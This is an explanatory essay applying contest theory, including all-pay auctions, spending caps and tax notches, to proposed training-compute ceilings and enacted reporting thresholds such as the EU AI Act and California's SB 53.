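# Training-compute limits as effort caps in the AI race

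## Compute limits and the contest model

A training-compute limit attaches legal consequences to the amount of computation a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, the developer runs data through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the network performs well. Some governments already attach duties to large training runs, and researchers have proposed much stricter limits, up to a worldwide ban on training above a fixed amount of computation. Much of the case for these bans rests on the worry that developers are in a race each fears losing, and that none can safely slow down alone.

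Economists study races of this sort with contest theory, which models rivals who spend to win a prize and can't recover what they spend, whether they win or lose. The standard cases are lobbying, litigation and patent races. The theory has exact results on how a spending cap affects the rivals, and a cap does not always make them spend less. How far these results apply to AI depends on how closely training compute resembles effort in a contest.

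### Training compute as effort

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a machine performs each second. A cluster of chips running at 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^25 FLOP.

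That is expensive. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prices 16 H100s at about $500,000. On those figures, a four-month run of 10^25 FLOP, which averages about 10^18 FLOP/s, needs about $31 million of chips, and a four-month run of 10^27 FLOP needs about $3.1 billion. Buildings, electricity and staff cost extra.

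The cost is also largely sunk. A developer whose model comes second cannot recover the chip time, power or salaries. The chips are a partial exception, since their owner can sell them or use them to train another model or serve customers. The effort a developer loses therefore includes the use of the chips but not their full purchase price.

Compute is a good measure of effort only if it has a substantial effect on who wins. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call total training compute a key determinant of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues describe capability as the product of computing power and better algorithms, and warn that if a government limits only one, capability can keep rising through the other. A developer with better methods can therefore beat a rival who used more compute, so compute becomes a worse measure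 of effort as developers' methods diverge.

Lawmakers also have reason to limit compute rather than developers' other inputs because compute is easier to measure. An inspector can in principle count the operations a set of chips has performed, but there is no agreed unit for research talent or the quality of an idea.

### Where the frontier stands

Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates of training compute exist for only some models because developers publish so little. They give about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They class both as near the 2025 frontier but not at it. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that no system trained up to then had used as much as 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run of that time therefore used between 5×10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a two-hundredfold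 range.

Developers have published no training-compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, and Aguirre's upper bound may no longer hold. Al Ramiah and colleagues, citing the research group Epoch AI, report that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. That is about 4.5 times a year, or tenfold every eighteen months. A developer who was at 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 and kept to that pace would have reached 10^27 in the second half of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it is reason enough not to assume that 10^27 is out of reach.

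### Three kinds of limit

A reporting threshold is a compute level above which training stays lawful but brings duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, treat such a threshold as a filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny, with regulation coming through that scrutiny. The limits that governments have adopted are of this kind. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework that the United States issued in January 2025. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European level by the end of 2028, so a threshold that once covered only a few leading models would by then cover many.

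A ceiling is a limit on training compute that no one may exceed at any price. No government has enacted one. The difference between a ceiling and a duty or fine matters in a contest because a developer can choose to bear a duty or fine if the prize is large enough, but it can't choose to exceed a ceiling.

A share limit restricts the fraction of its chips that a developer may use for research and training, leaving the rest for serving customers. It doesn't limit how many chips the developer may own, so two firms under the same limit can train at very different scales.

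Whatever its kind, a limit has an effect only if it is binding, which means that it changes what at least one developer does.

### The proposed ceilings

The compute ceilings discussed most often come from four proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares them in a survey of how states might enforce agreements on AI. The entry on *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Miotti and colleagues, is also based on this survey.

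| Proposal | Ceiling | Level at which oversight begins | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an illustration only | None | None below the ceiling |
| Miotti and colleagues, as Koopmanschap and Barten list them | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |
| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP, adjustable | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting |

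The survey's descriptions of two of these rows need correcting. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit in the Al Ramiah proposal, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an initial figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and they leave the actual number to a future governing body. The mismatch is odd, given that Koopmanschap worked on both papers. The survey also says that licensing starts at 10^25 FLOP in Aguirre's proposal, but he proposes in his chapter that developers report at that level, and he ties licences to tiers of capability.

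Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP applies to all the computation behind a model's output. In an appendix, Keep the Future Human defines training to include data preparation and fine-tuning, the later adjustment of an already trained model. The ceiling is therefore tighter than one of the same size on the main training run alone.

The highest and lowest ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, and they would have affected developers in 2025 very differently. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used four and five times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow. Both models could have used twice as much compute without exceeding 10^25, and a ceiling of 10^27 would not have constrained any developer. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit. They argue that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting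 it too low.

A contest model assumes that a compute ceiling holds. In practice, a lower ceiling is harder to enforce because a violator needs fewer chips to exceed it. At Aguirre's rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, reaching 10^27 FLOP in four months would take some 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a facility of that size difficult to hide, though they do not rule it out. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take 100 chips, which by their account fit in a twelve-metre container with no cooling equipment conspicuous in satellite images. The ease of hiding so few chips is presumably part of why Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach that group's proposed ceiling.

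Al Ramiah and colleagues favour enforcing compute limits through hardware. In their design, a tamper-proof processor beside each chip counts the operations behind every intermediate result and passes the count along as a receipt, so that an auditor can trace a finished model back to its random starting point and calculate the total. No such hardware is on the market. They also concede that a developer could evade per-chip caps by splitting one large run into pieces that each stay below the limit.

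### Two developers and one prize

The all-pay contest is the simplest contest with the features of a race. The contestant with the highest effort wins the prize, and every contestant bears the cost of its own effort, win or lose. Suppose two developers compete to build a decisive model. Each chooses how much to spend without seeing the other's choice. A developer's prize value is the amount of money winning is worth to it, and each developer knows both prize values. The leader is the developer more likely to win when there is no limit, and the laggard is the other.

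Suppose winning is worth $40 billion to the leader and $20 billion to the laggard. The leader's prize may be larger because it has more customers or government backing. The difference can also represent a gap in efficiency, since a developer with a $20 billion prize that gets twice the effort out of each dollar chooses the same effort as one with a $40 billion prize and ordinary costs. These amounts are illustrative and are not estimates of any real firm's prospects.

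An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. This contest has no equilibrium in which both sides spend fixed amounts. If both plan to spend $8 billion, either could add a little and win outright instead of leaving the result to a coin toss. If the leader plans $12 billion and the laggard $8 billion, the laggard would lose both the contest and its $8 billion, so it would do better to spend nothing. But then the leader would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the laggard could overtake it cheaply. A developer whose spending a rival can predict will either lose to a slightly larger effort or spend more than it needed to. Each must therefore be unpredictable, which in the model means drawing its spending at random from a range.

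The prizes determine the odds of winning. The laggard will never spend more than $20 billion, since that is all it stands to win. The leader can therefore spend slightly more than $20 billion, win for certain and keep a profit of about $20 billion, so it will not accept a plan that yields less. If the leader spends almost nothing, it must win half the time to earn $20 billion, which is possible only if the laggard spends nothing at all half the time. The laggard earns zero whenever it stays out, so every other amount it is willing to spend must also earn it zero on average. If it earned more by entering, it would never stay out.

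Writing V for the leader's prize and v for the laggard's, these conditions give the whole equilibrium:

- The leader spends an amount anywhere between 0 and v, all amounts being equally likely. Its average is v/2.
- The laggard stays out with probability 1 − v/V. Otherwise it too spends an amount between 0 and v, all equally likely. Its average, counting the times it stays out, is v²/(2V).
- The leader wins with probability 1 − v/(2V) and makes an expected profit of V − v. The laggard's expected profit is zero.

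This result is a theorem. Hillman and Riley solved the contest with unequal prizes in 1989, and in 1996 Baye, Kovenock and de Vries described all its equilibria for any number of contestants. With these numbers, the leader's expected spending is $10 billion and the laggard's is $5 billion, for a total of $15 billion. The leader wins 75% of the time, because half the time the laggard spends nothing and the leader wins by default, and in the other half both draw their spending from the same range and are equally likely to win.

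The laggard holds back because winning is worth more to its rival, and it would spend more without that disadvantage. If the leader's prize fell to $20 billion to match the laggard's, each developer would spend $10 billion on average, and total spending would rise from $15 billion to $20 billion even though the leader's prize had shrunk. Any change that reduces the leader's advantage over the laggard levels the contest.

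Spending in the example is in dollars, but the ceilings are in FLOP. Converting between them requires a price for compute, and as that price falls, the same ceiling corresponds to fewer dollars.

### Who takes part

The economists Naudé and Dimitri have built an all-pay model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities comparable to a person's across all kinds of problem. In their version, the highest spender does not automatically win. A team that invests x while its rival invests y succeeds with probability a·x/(b + x + y), where a is the highest probability of success the team's technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research, which means even a team with no rival may fail. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs a team c. Each team maximizes its probability of winning, on the sole condition that it does not expect to lose money.

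That condition implies that a team breaks even as long as the combined investment of both teams stays at or below a/c − b, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. A team with better technology, lower costs or an easier research path has a higher coefficient. Since each team cares only about its chances, it keeps investing until the total reaches its own coefficient. The team with the higher coefficient therefore pushes the total past the point at which the other could break even, and the other stays out. Only teams that tie for the highest coefficient take part, however many might have entered. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that a race to something as difficult as AGI is unlikely to have many entrants.

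The result depends on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri show that if the stronger team seeks profit instead of the best chance of winning, it invests less and can leave room for the weaker one. In an example with made-up numbers, both teams have b = 0.1 and c = 1, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker, which gives coefficients of 0.7 and 0.5. When both seek the best chance of winning, the stronger team invests 0.7 of the prize and the weaker nothing. When the stronger team seeks profit instead, it invests 0.15 and the weaker 0.35. Total investment falls to 0.5, and most of it now comes from the team with the worse technology.

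The contest with prizes of $40 billion and $20 billion falls between these outcomes. Both developers seek profit, and the laggard stays out half the time. But Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved a result close to Naudé and Dimitri's conclusion for that kind of contest. When every contestant values the prize differently, only the two who value it most spend anything.

Naudé and Dimitri support their claim that few teams compete at the front with a 2018 count of machine-learning patent applications, in which Amazon, IBM and Google were far ahead. The count supports the claim, but it was a poor guide to which teams compete. It did not place OpenAI or DeepSeek in the top three, and both made near-frontier models that Scher and colleagues list for 2025.

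Naudé and Dimitri dismiss an outright ban on work towards AGI as infeasible. Their recommendations include a tax on the winner that rises with the danger of what it has built. In their model, the tax lowers every team's competition coefficient, and a high enough rate stops all investment. Results about prizes and taxes cannot substitute for results about compute caps, because a tax reduces the value of winning, while a cap leaves the prize unchanged and restricts what teams may do to win it.

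### What the model leaves out

The all-pay contest has one winner, while several AI developers can sell their models and profit at the same time. If the runner-up is sure to earn $5 billion however little it spends, the contest model still works with the prize redefined as the difference between first and second place. The equilibrium has the same form, with smaller numbers. This adjustment doesn't work if developers must also spend to earn second place. Naudé and Dimitri add a lesser prize of this kind, which more than one team can obtain, and find that it raises investment because a team that misses the main prize may still win the lesser one.

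The contest also has developers choose their effort once, all at the same time, whereas AI progress is gradual. Real developers train one model after another, watch how their rivals do, and decide again. A lead can therefore be measured in time. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A developer that sees itself falling behind may give up early or redouble its effort, but the contest includes neither response.

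The contest model's least realistic assumptions are about information. It treats prize values as common knowledge and current spending as completely secret. In practice, developers can only guess what winning is worth to a rival, but they can see a fair amount of what the rival is building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and located the facilities that house 15% of the total. An outsider can thus learn roughly how many chips a competitor holds, but it is much harder to tell how many are training the next model and how many are serving customers. The effort a rival puts into training therefore does stay hidden until its new model comes out. Uncertainty about prizes also makes the randomising in the contest model less strange, because a developer that settles on a definite budget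 for private reasons looks random to a competitor who does not know them.

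## When a hard ceiling raises total spending

The economists Che and Gale proved in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a limit on what each contestant may spend can raise the total spending of two unequal contestants. Their contestants are lobbyists who want a political favour, such as a government contract. The model is the all-pay contest, except that neither side may spend more than a fixed amount m. If both spend the same, each has an even chance of winning.

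### The leader's power to outbid

In the earlier example, the prize is worth $40 billion to the leader and $20 billion to the laggard. Without a cap, the leader can always outspend the laggard, so the laggard stays out half the time and the leader spends an average of only $10 billion.

Now suppose a law forbids either developer to spend more than $9 billion. If the laggard spends the full $9 billion, the leader can match it but not outbid it, so each has an even chance of winning. For the laggard, an even chance at $20 billion is worth $10 billion, so it expects to make $1 billion after costs, which is better than staying out. The leader's even chance is worth $20 billion, which leaves it $11 billion after costs. A developer that spent less than its rival's $9 billion would certainly lose, so both spend exactly $9 billion and neither has any reason to randomise.

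The cap cut the leader's spending from $10 billion to $9 billion and raised the laggard's from $5 billion to $9 billion, so total spending rose from $15 billion to $18 billion. The leader's chance of winning fell from 75% to 50%.

All this holds only when the cap is below half the laggard's prize, so that an even chance of winning is worth more than the laggard spends. At a cap of $12 billion, a laggard that always matched the leader would lose $2 billion on average, so it goes back to staying out some of the time.

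### Where the total rises and where it falls

With V for the leader's prize and v for the laggard's, Che and Gale's theorem divides the possible caps as follows:

- A cap above v has no effect, because nobody would have spent that much.
- A cap between v/2 and v leaves expected total spending at v(V + v)/(2V), the same as without a cap. The odds of winning do not change either.
- A cap between v(V + v)/(4V) and v/2 makes both contestants spend m. The total is 2m, which is more than without a cap.
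- A cap below v(V + v)/(4V) also makes both spend m, but 2m is now less than the total without a cap.

In the example, the boundaries are $20 billion, $10 billion and $7.5 billion. The table applies the formulas to several caps, with money in billions of dollars.

| Cap | Leader's average spending | Laggard's average spending | Total | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Laggard's expected profit |
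|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% | 11 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 50% | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 16 | 6 |

A $6 billion cap cuts the total to $12 billion, but the laggard still spends more than the $5 billion it averaged without a cap. Only a cap below $5 billion keeps both developers below their former averages.

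The $15 billion cap is binding, but it doesn't change any of the averages. The leader spends the full $15 billion half the time and otherwise some amount up to $10 billion. The laggard stays out half the time, spends $15 billion a quarter of the time, and otherwise spends up to $10 billion. Neither spends between $10 billion and $15 billion, because the odds of winning jump at the cap. Spending that would have been above the cap falls to it, spending that would have been just below rises to it, and the two shifts cancel out.

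A cap of $10.1 billion leaves expected total spending at $15 billion, but a cap of $9.9 billion raises it to $19.8 billion. When the cap is just above $10 billion, the leader almost always spends the maximum, and the laggard is equally likely to spend about the same or nothing. When the cap is just below $10 billion, the laggard always takes part. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, attribute the jump in total spending to this change, in which the laggard's entire probability of spending nothing shifts to spending the cap. At exactly $10 billion, the contest has many equilibria, with totals anywhere from $15 billion to $20 billion. If a regulator sets a cap near this boundary, a small error in estimating the laggard's prize could lead to a very different result.

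A cap can raise total spending more when the rivals are further apart, because the leader's advantage had kept competition weak. If the leader's prize were $22 billion and the laggard's still $20 billion, only caps between about $9.5 billion and $10 billion would raise total spending, and by 5% at most. If the leader's prize were $200 billion, any cap between $5.5 billion and $10 billion would raise it, by up to 82%. The increase is always below 100%, and no cap increases spending between equal rivals.

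### Who would favour such a cap

The laggard gains from any cap below $10 billion, and gains more from a lower one. The leader loses, with its profit falling from $20 billion to $11 billion at the $9 billion cap. Even a cap close to zero would only bring the leader's profit back to about $20 billion, half of the $40 billion prize.

A leader with a smaller advantage could be better off under a strict cap. If its prize were $30 billion, it would make $10 billion without a cap. Under a strict cap it would have an even chance at the prize, worth $15 billion before spending, so it would expect to make more than $10 billion under any cap below $5 billion. Near-equal rivals can therefore both have reason to support a low cap, while a clear leader has reason to oppose one.

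In Che and Gale's model, the money goes to a politician, who collects more when the cap falls in the range that raises spending. AI developers' money goes to chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers. These sellers would take in $3 billion more under the $9 billion cap and $3 billion less under the $6 billion cap, so they have a reason to prefer a loose ceiling to a strict one.

Che and Gale count levelling as a loss to society because the prize goes more often to the contestant who values it less. They add that this holds only if the prize's private value matches its value to the public. A developer may value winning more because it expects to keep more of the gains, in which case its victory is no better for anyone else. Che and Gale's argument about waste doesn't depend on that assumption, because if some share of every dollar spent produces nothing useful, a cap that raises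 total spending also raises the waste.

### The ranges in FLOP

Epoch AI calculates the cost of a training run by dividing its total FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. It estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run, and used 246 million H100-hours at a cost of $490 million. That is about $2 per H100-hour and $1 per 10^18 FLOP.

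In the example, caps between $7.5 billion and $10 billion raise spending. At this 2025 price, they correspond to roughly 8×10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, and a ceiling has to be below about 5×10^27 FLOP to restrain both developers. But the price can change quickly. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* gives a one-year rental price of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. If chips worked at Grok 4's rate, a ceiling of 9×10^27 FLOP would have cost about $7.5 billion to reach at the October price and $10.4 billion at the March price. In October that ceiling would have been at the bottom of the range that raises spending, and in March it would have been above the range.

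The highest of the proposed ceilings, 10^27 FLOP, corresponds to about $1 billion. With prizes of $40 billion and $20 billion, it would cut total spending from $15 billion to $2 billion. Under the formulas, a cap raises total spending only if the laggard's prize is between two and four times the cap, or roughly $2 billion to $4 billion for this ceiling.

Nobody can observe a prize value, but spending gives some idea of it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers serving customers as well as training, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even so, a company that spends this much presumably expects to gain more than $4 billion from winning. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would then restrain both developers in a contest between two of that size. The result is less clear if the laggard is a smaller company. Epoch AI reports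 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but revenue doesn't include whatever a government would pay for its own country's firm to win.

The theorem also assumes that both developers can reach the ceiling. A $9 billion training run at Grok 4's rate would occupy about 1.6 million H100s for four months, and a developer with enough money may still be unable to get them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for chips at the cloud companies, and The Technology Express reports that capacity available to rent without a long contract had sold out.

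Suppose the laggard can get only $4 billion worth of compute. The leader can then win for certain by spending slightly more than $4 billion, so a $9 billion ceiling doesn't constrain it or make the contest more even. The reasoning used for the contest without a cap still applies, and it gives average spending of $3.6 billion for the leader and $0.2 billion for the laggard, with the leader winning 99% of the time.

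If the government then lowers the ceiling to $4 billion, both developers can reach it and the leader can no longer outbid the laggard. Both spend $4 billion, and total spending more than doubles, from $3.8 billion to $8 billion. The laggard's chip shortage had been holding down the leader's spending too, and the lower ceiling removes that effect. By the same calculation, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would raise total spending if the laggard had chips for between one and about two times that amount. This applies only when the leader has one serious rival, since another well-supplied competitor would keep the leader's spending up. *Allocation Games with Caps* solves all-pay contests in which the contestants face unequal caps, and reports that such caps can raise total effort significantly. In the example here, unequal caps lower effort instead because the tighter cap is on the weaker developer.

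### When prizes are uncertain

In Che and Gale's model, each contestant knows exactly what winning is worth to the other. Suppose instead that each developer knows only its own prize and thinks its rival's is equally likely to be anything from zero to $40 billion. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, derive how much contestants spend in this case. Without a cap, a developer with a prize of p billion dollars spends p²/80 billion, or $5 billion for a $20 billion prize and $20 billion for a $40 billion prize.

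Under a $9 billion cap, every developer with a prize above $18 billion spends the full $9 billion, and those with smaller prizes spend as before. The cap therefore makes some developers spend more and others less. If both developers have prizes of $20 billion, their total spending rises from $10 billion to $18 billion. If both have prizes of $40 billion, it falls from $40 billion to $18 billion. Averaged over all possible pairs of prizes, total spending falls from $13.3 billion to $11.1 billion.

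Matějka and colleagues prove that lowering the cap always reduces average effort if all the prizes come from the same distribution. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, likewise find that a cap can't raise average effort when each additional unit of effort costs no more than the last.

A cap can lower average total spending even when the developers know each other's prizes, as long as the government does not. Matějka and colleagues prove this for two contestants whose prizes are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range. With a range from zero to $40 billion, their formula gives an expected total of $11.1 billion without a cap and $9.7 billion with a $9 billion cap. They argue that lawmakers should judge a cap by this average, because legislation lasts for years and nobody can predict which contests it will govern. That seems right for a compute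 treaty too, except that lawmakers may already know which developer is ahead.

*Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* (Sahuguet, 2006) covers that exception. One contestant's prize is drawn from a range that extends higher than the other's. Everyone knows which contestant this is, but each contestant knows only the exact value of its own prize. Sahuguet proves that some binding cap still raises expected total spending, but the increase is tiny. When prizes run from zero to $80 billion for the leader and from zero to $40 billion for the laggard, the formulas give a gain of less than 0.001%. If the leader's range instead extends to $400 billion, the best cap adds about 0.15%.

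These ranges all start at zero, so the developers know very little about each other. If everyone knows that both prizes are above $18 billion, the original reasoning works again. Under a $9 billion cap, matching the other's spending is then worth more to either developer than it costs, whatever the exact prizes, so both spend $9 billion. Che and Gale also don't think their result depends crucially on complete information, and say it depends on one side's known advantage. The calculations show that this advantage must be fairly well known for the effect to be large.

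Developers may also disagree about how large the prize is, even when it would be worth the same to any of them. Sela and Haimanko study two such contestants, one better informed than the other, and find that some caps raise total effort. A cap can even turn the better-informed contestant's advantage into a disadvantage. Chen (2019), in *On the effects of bid caps in all-pay auctions*, identifies one reason a cap can encourage spending here. A developer that beats its rival has reason to worry that the rival spent less because it had learned the prize was small, and a cap eases that worry. Chen also finds effects that discourage spending, so whether a cap raises or lowers spending depends on the case.

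The increase can also disappear without private information. Olszewski and Siegel show that in contests with very many contestants and prizes, a cap lowers total effort even under complete information, again provided that further effort doesn't become more expensive. In a two-sided contest, a cap can change the two sides' plans very differently because the leader faces a weak opponent and the laggard a strong one, whereas in a very large contest everyone faces nearly the same competition. Only a few developers are at the front of AI, so on this point AI development is closer to Che and Gale's model, although they note that a low cap can also draw in contestants who would otherwise have stayed out.

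The condition about cost matters when chips are scarce, because a developer that wants a million more may have to pay more for each. Gavious and colleagues find that a cap can raise average effort when costs rise in this way and there are enough contestants. *Bid caps in large contests*, the published version of Olszewski and Siegel's work, finds that a hard cap always lowers the total cost of effort, even where it raises total effort. Under a hard cap on training compute, developers could together use more FLOP while spending less money.

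### When spending buys only a better chance

*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) compares the all-pay contest with a lottery, in which a developer that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). Outspending the rival by 10% gives the developer a 52% chance of winning the lottery, whereas it would be certain to win the all-pay contest. Fang proves that a cap never raises total spending in the lottery, although Che and Gale found that it can in the all-pay contest.

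In the lottery without a cap, with prizes worth $40 billion to the leader and $20 billion to the laggard, the leader spends $8.9 billion and the laggard $4.4 billion in equilibrium, for a total of $13.3 billion. A $9 billion cap has no effect because neither developer wanted to spend that much. A $6 billion cap lowers the leader's spending to $6 billion and raises the laggard's to about $5 billion, so the total falls to $11 billion. The laggard has no reason to spend up to the cap because matching the leader no longer brings a sudden increase in its chances. The cap still makes the contest more even, reducing the leader's chance of winning from 67% to 55%.

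Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, similarly find that someone who wanted to maximise total effort would impose no cap. Their model has several unequal contestants, and the highest spender may lose. They represent chance by raising each contestant's spending to a power r before comparing the results. The lottery has r = 1, and the contest approaches the all-pay model as r grows without limit. The two-contestant results in their appendix cover values of r up to 1, where small differences in spending have little effect on who wins.

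AI resembles the lottery more than the all-pay contest in this respect. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, but Scher and colleagues still class DeepSeek-R1 as near the 2025 frontier. If a model can be that close with less than a hundredth of the compute, an advantage of a few percent is very unlikely to decide who wins. People who call AI a winner-takes-all race are usually making a claim about the prize, and that claim may be true even if a small lead in compute doesn't guarantee a win.

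A hard ceiling on training compute is therefore more likely to lower total spending than to raise it. The increase Che and Gale describe would be a serious possibility if two developers had nearly the same methods, knew roughly what winning was worth to each other, and both had the chips to train at the ceiling. The weaker developer's response depends less on the choice of model. It spends more under the $6 billion cap in both the lottery and the all-pay contest, so a government that wants to slow the weaker developer too needs a lower ceiling than one that only wants to reduce total spending.

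## Reporting thresholds and fines as limits that can be crossed

Under current laws, a developer that crosses a reporting threshold takes on duties and risks a fine if it neglects them. In a contest, such a threshold makes further effort more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Its effect depends on how large the added expense is relative to the prize, and on whether that expense jumps at the threshold or rises gradually beyond it.

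### The enacted thresholds

The United States set an early threshold in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on models that used more than 10^26 operations in training. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the main thresholds now come from the European Union and individual American states.

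| Law | Compute level | Revenue test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

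Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

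Under California's SB 53, every developer that trains models with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report with each new one. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and only they can be fined. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued that without it developers would have a growing incentive to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

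Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 inspired the other two and is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. None of these laws is meant to slow training, so they haven't failed if training doesn't slow.

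Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a price of about $1 per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, a developer reaches the European threshold after spending roughly $10 million on compute and the Californian threshold after spending $100 million. Grok 4 used fifty times as much compute as the European threshold and five times as much as the Californian one.

### Stopping just below a threshold

In economics, a notch is a level at which cost jumps by a fixed amount. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied notches in Pakistan's income tax, where crossing a bracket boundary raised the tax rate on a person's whole income.

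Suppose the tax rate is 5% of all income for anyone earning up to $10,000 and 10% of all income for anyone earning more. A person who earns $10,000 keeps $9,500, while one who earns $10,400 keeps only $9,360. The extra $400 brings $540 of extra tax, an implicit tax rate of 135%. Nobody should choose to earn between $10,000 and about $10,556, because they could work less and keep more. People who would otherwise have earned a little over $10,000 should stop at the boundary, so a count of taxpayers by income should show a cluster just below it, which economists call bunching, and a gap just above.

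Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching in the Pakistani records, but also many people in the range where nobody should be. Most taxpayers there had not responded to the notch. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, such as not knowing the rules or being unable to adjust income precisely.

The same arithmetic applies to compute. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with the duties above 10^26 FLOP costs a developer $25 million, enough to pay fifty specialists $500,000 each for a year. A developer that goes 10% over the threshold then pays $10 million for the extra compute and $25 million for compliance, an implicit tax of 250% on the extra compute. The tax falls to 25% at twice the threshold and to about 6% at Grok 4's scale.

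The width of the empty band depends on what the extra compute is worth. If each extra dollar of compute brings the developer $1.50, it nets 50 cents and must spend another $50 million to recover the cost of the duties, so it should never train between 10^26 and 1.5×10^26 FLOP. If each dollar brings $3, the band ends at about 1.13×10^26. In the tax case, a person inside the band has less money and less free time than at the boundary, so being there is a mistake for everyone. But a larger training run at least produces a better model, so a developer that values the improvement highly enough has no band to avoid.

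A test for bunching would count models by training compute and compare the number just below a threshold with the number expected from a smooth trend. It would need compute figures accurate to within a few percent, because an error of a factor of two would move a model across the whole range being examined. Kleven and Waseem had detailed tax records, but AI developers publish few compute figures. The test would also need many models close to the threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the European threshold counts models of every size above it, and few of those will lie within 50% of it.

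A researcher would also have to rule out other explanations. The thresholds are round numbers, which developers may favour for their own reasons. Comparing the results with models from before the law, or with a level that had no legal meaning, such as 10^24 FLOP, would help to separate that preference from the effect of the law. A cluster of reported figures below the threshold could mean that developers had trained smaller models, or only that they had left some computation out of the count.

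### Penalties that rise gradually

Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, objected to Che and Gale's original result, arguing that contestants can often exceed a spending cap at a price. They cited Ehud Barak's party, which was fined $3.2 million after Israel's 1999 election for illegally raising $1.2 million, and American baseball, where a team over the salary cap pays a luxury tax proportional to the excess.

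In Kaplan and Wettstein's model, both contestants face the same costs. A cap makes spending above it more expensive but never impossible, and the cost rises continuously. They prove that such a cap does not change either contestant's chance of winning or expected outlay, including penalties.

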